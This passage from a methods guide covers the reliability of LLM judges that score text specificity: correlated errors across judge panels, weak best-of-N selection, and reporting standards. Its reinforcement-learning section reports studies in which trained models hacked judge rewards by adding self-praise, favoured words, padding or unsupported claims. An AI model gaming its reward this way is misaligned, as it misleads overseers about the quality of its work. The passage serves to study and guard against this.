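Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of the error is shared. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for repeated votes in the previous section then gives:

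independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five judges provide 1.96 of those votes, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would provide fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time, so agreement among judges is not a safe reason to skip a human check.

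The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli picked the best judge using the same results, which inflates its score a little, but hardly by the 6.5-point gap on the first of these datasets. The test also included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers.

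A well-known 2024 study found that panels of smaller models did better than a single large judge. Kohli attributes the difference to the study's comparing panels with the average judge, since a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know which judge is best. If the researcher has enough human labels to identify the best judge, using it alone is usually cheaper.

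If errors in specificity scores were correlated to the same degree, averaging nine judges would shrink the typical error by about a third, compared with two thirds for independent judges. In Kohli's tests, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### What each use requires of the judge

How accurate a judge has to be depends on what the researcher does with its scores:

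| Use | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Comparing the average specificity of groups of texts | Its average error must be the same for each group, or the researcher must correct each group separately. |
| Picking the most specific of several answers | It must put answers to the same question in the right order. |
| Rewarding a model during training | Its scores must stay accurate on texts that the model writes to raise them. |

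Errors in the scores matter least when comparing group averages, because random errors cancel out over many texts and an error that is the same in every group doesn't change the differences. But an error that varies between groups can create a false difference, as the credit for counterarguments may have done in Nair and Wang's study.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of uneven error. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of texts could overstate one generator's share of specific texts by 15 points and understate another's by 15. It could then rank the two generators in the wrong order unless their true shares differ by more than 30 points.

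### Picking the best of several answers

Researchers often have a model write several answers and keep the one a judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

Choosing answers by GPT-5's score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given, even though the overall correlation was 0.47, which many researchers would accept. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

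Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get good answers and others poor ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

The same thing can happen with specificity. Questions about train times tend to get more exact answers than questions about friendship. A judge that gave every answer about trains a 4 and every answer about friendship a 2 might correlate well with human scores, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two answers about trains.

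Ties made matters worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg had it compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both figures. Comparing answers in pairs also didn't always help when there were four to choose from.

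To check a specificity judge for this use, a researcher can subtract each question's average from both the judge's and the human scores before correlating them. A more direct check is to have people rate the answers the judge picks, as D'Antonio and colleagues did with SpeciTeller.

### Rewarding a model with the judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A scoring error that affects few texts at first can spread, because any habit that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the text.

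Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such errors on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with scores from a judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The trained models then took separate tests:

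| Reward during training | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge's score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus was artificial, and a real judge's biases may be weaker. But the models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Detailed answers are usually longer, so a model trained with a specificity judge that has a length bias might start padding quite early.

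Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria that a training judge marked as met or not met. At regular checkpoints, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

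Many of these errors occurred because the judge didn't check for exact detail. In 21% of all cases, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In another 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but strong judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the criteria, which mostly reward answers for what they include and were associated with longer answers containing more claims. They describe the evidence as correlational, and they did not count unsupported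 details separately.

A specificity score that gives credit for invented details would also do so when used as a reward. The reward should therefore count only details that the evidence supports and penalize the rest.

The researcher also needs scores from human readers or a different judge that are kept out of training, and should stop training when those scores stop improving. The training judge's own score doesn't show when this happens. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges all reached very high scores with those judges, while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Using judges that reasoned before scoring delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

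### What a report of specificity scores should state

Most of this list follows from Fiedler's advice on reporting, Zhu's advice on error rates, and the checks in earlier sections:

- **The measure:** which meaning of specificity the study uses, with the full prompt and scale.
- **The judge:** its exact version and settings, and any relationship to the generators.
- **The human labels:** how many texts people graded, how the researcher chose them, and how far the people agreed.
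- **The errors:** the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates for each generator, with intervals. For a checklist, the report should give error rates for each question too. In Zhu's test, five of 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the judge's 85 errors, which shows where to start rewriting.
- **The result:** the raw and corrected figures, the method of correction, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.
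- **The stability and bias tests:** what happened when the researcher repeated the run, reworded the prompt, changed the order of a pair and added padding.
- **The truth of the details:** the share that the evidence supports, or a statement that nobody checked.
- **The use:** for picking answers, the agreement within each question, the share of ties and the gain over random choice. For training, the scores from readers or a judge that the training didn't use.
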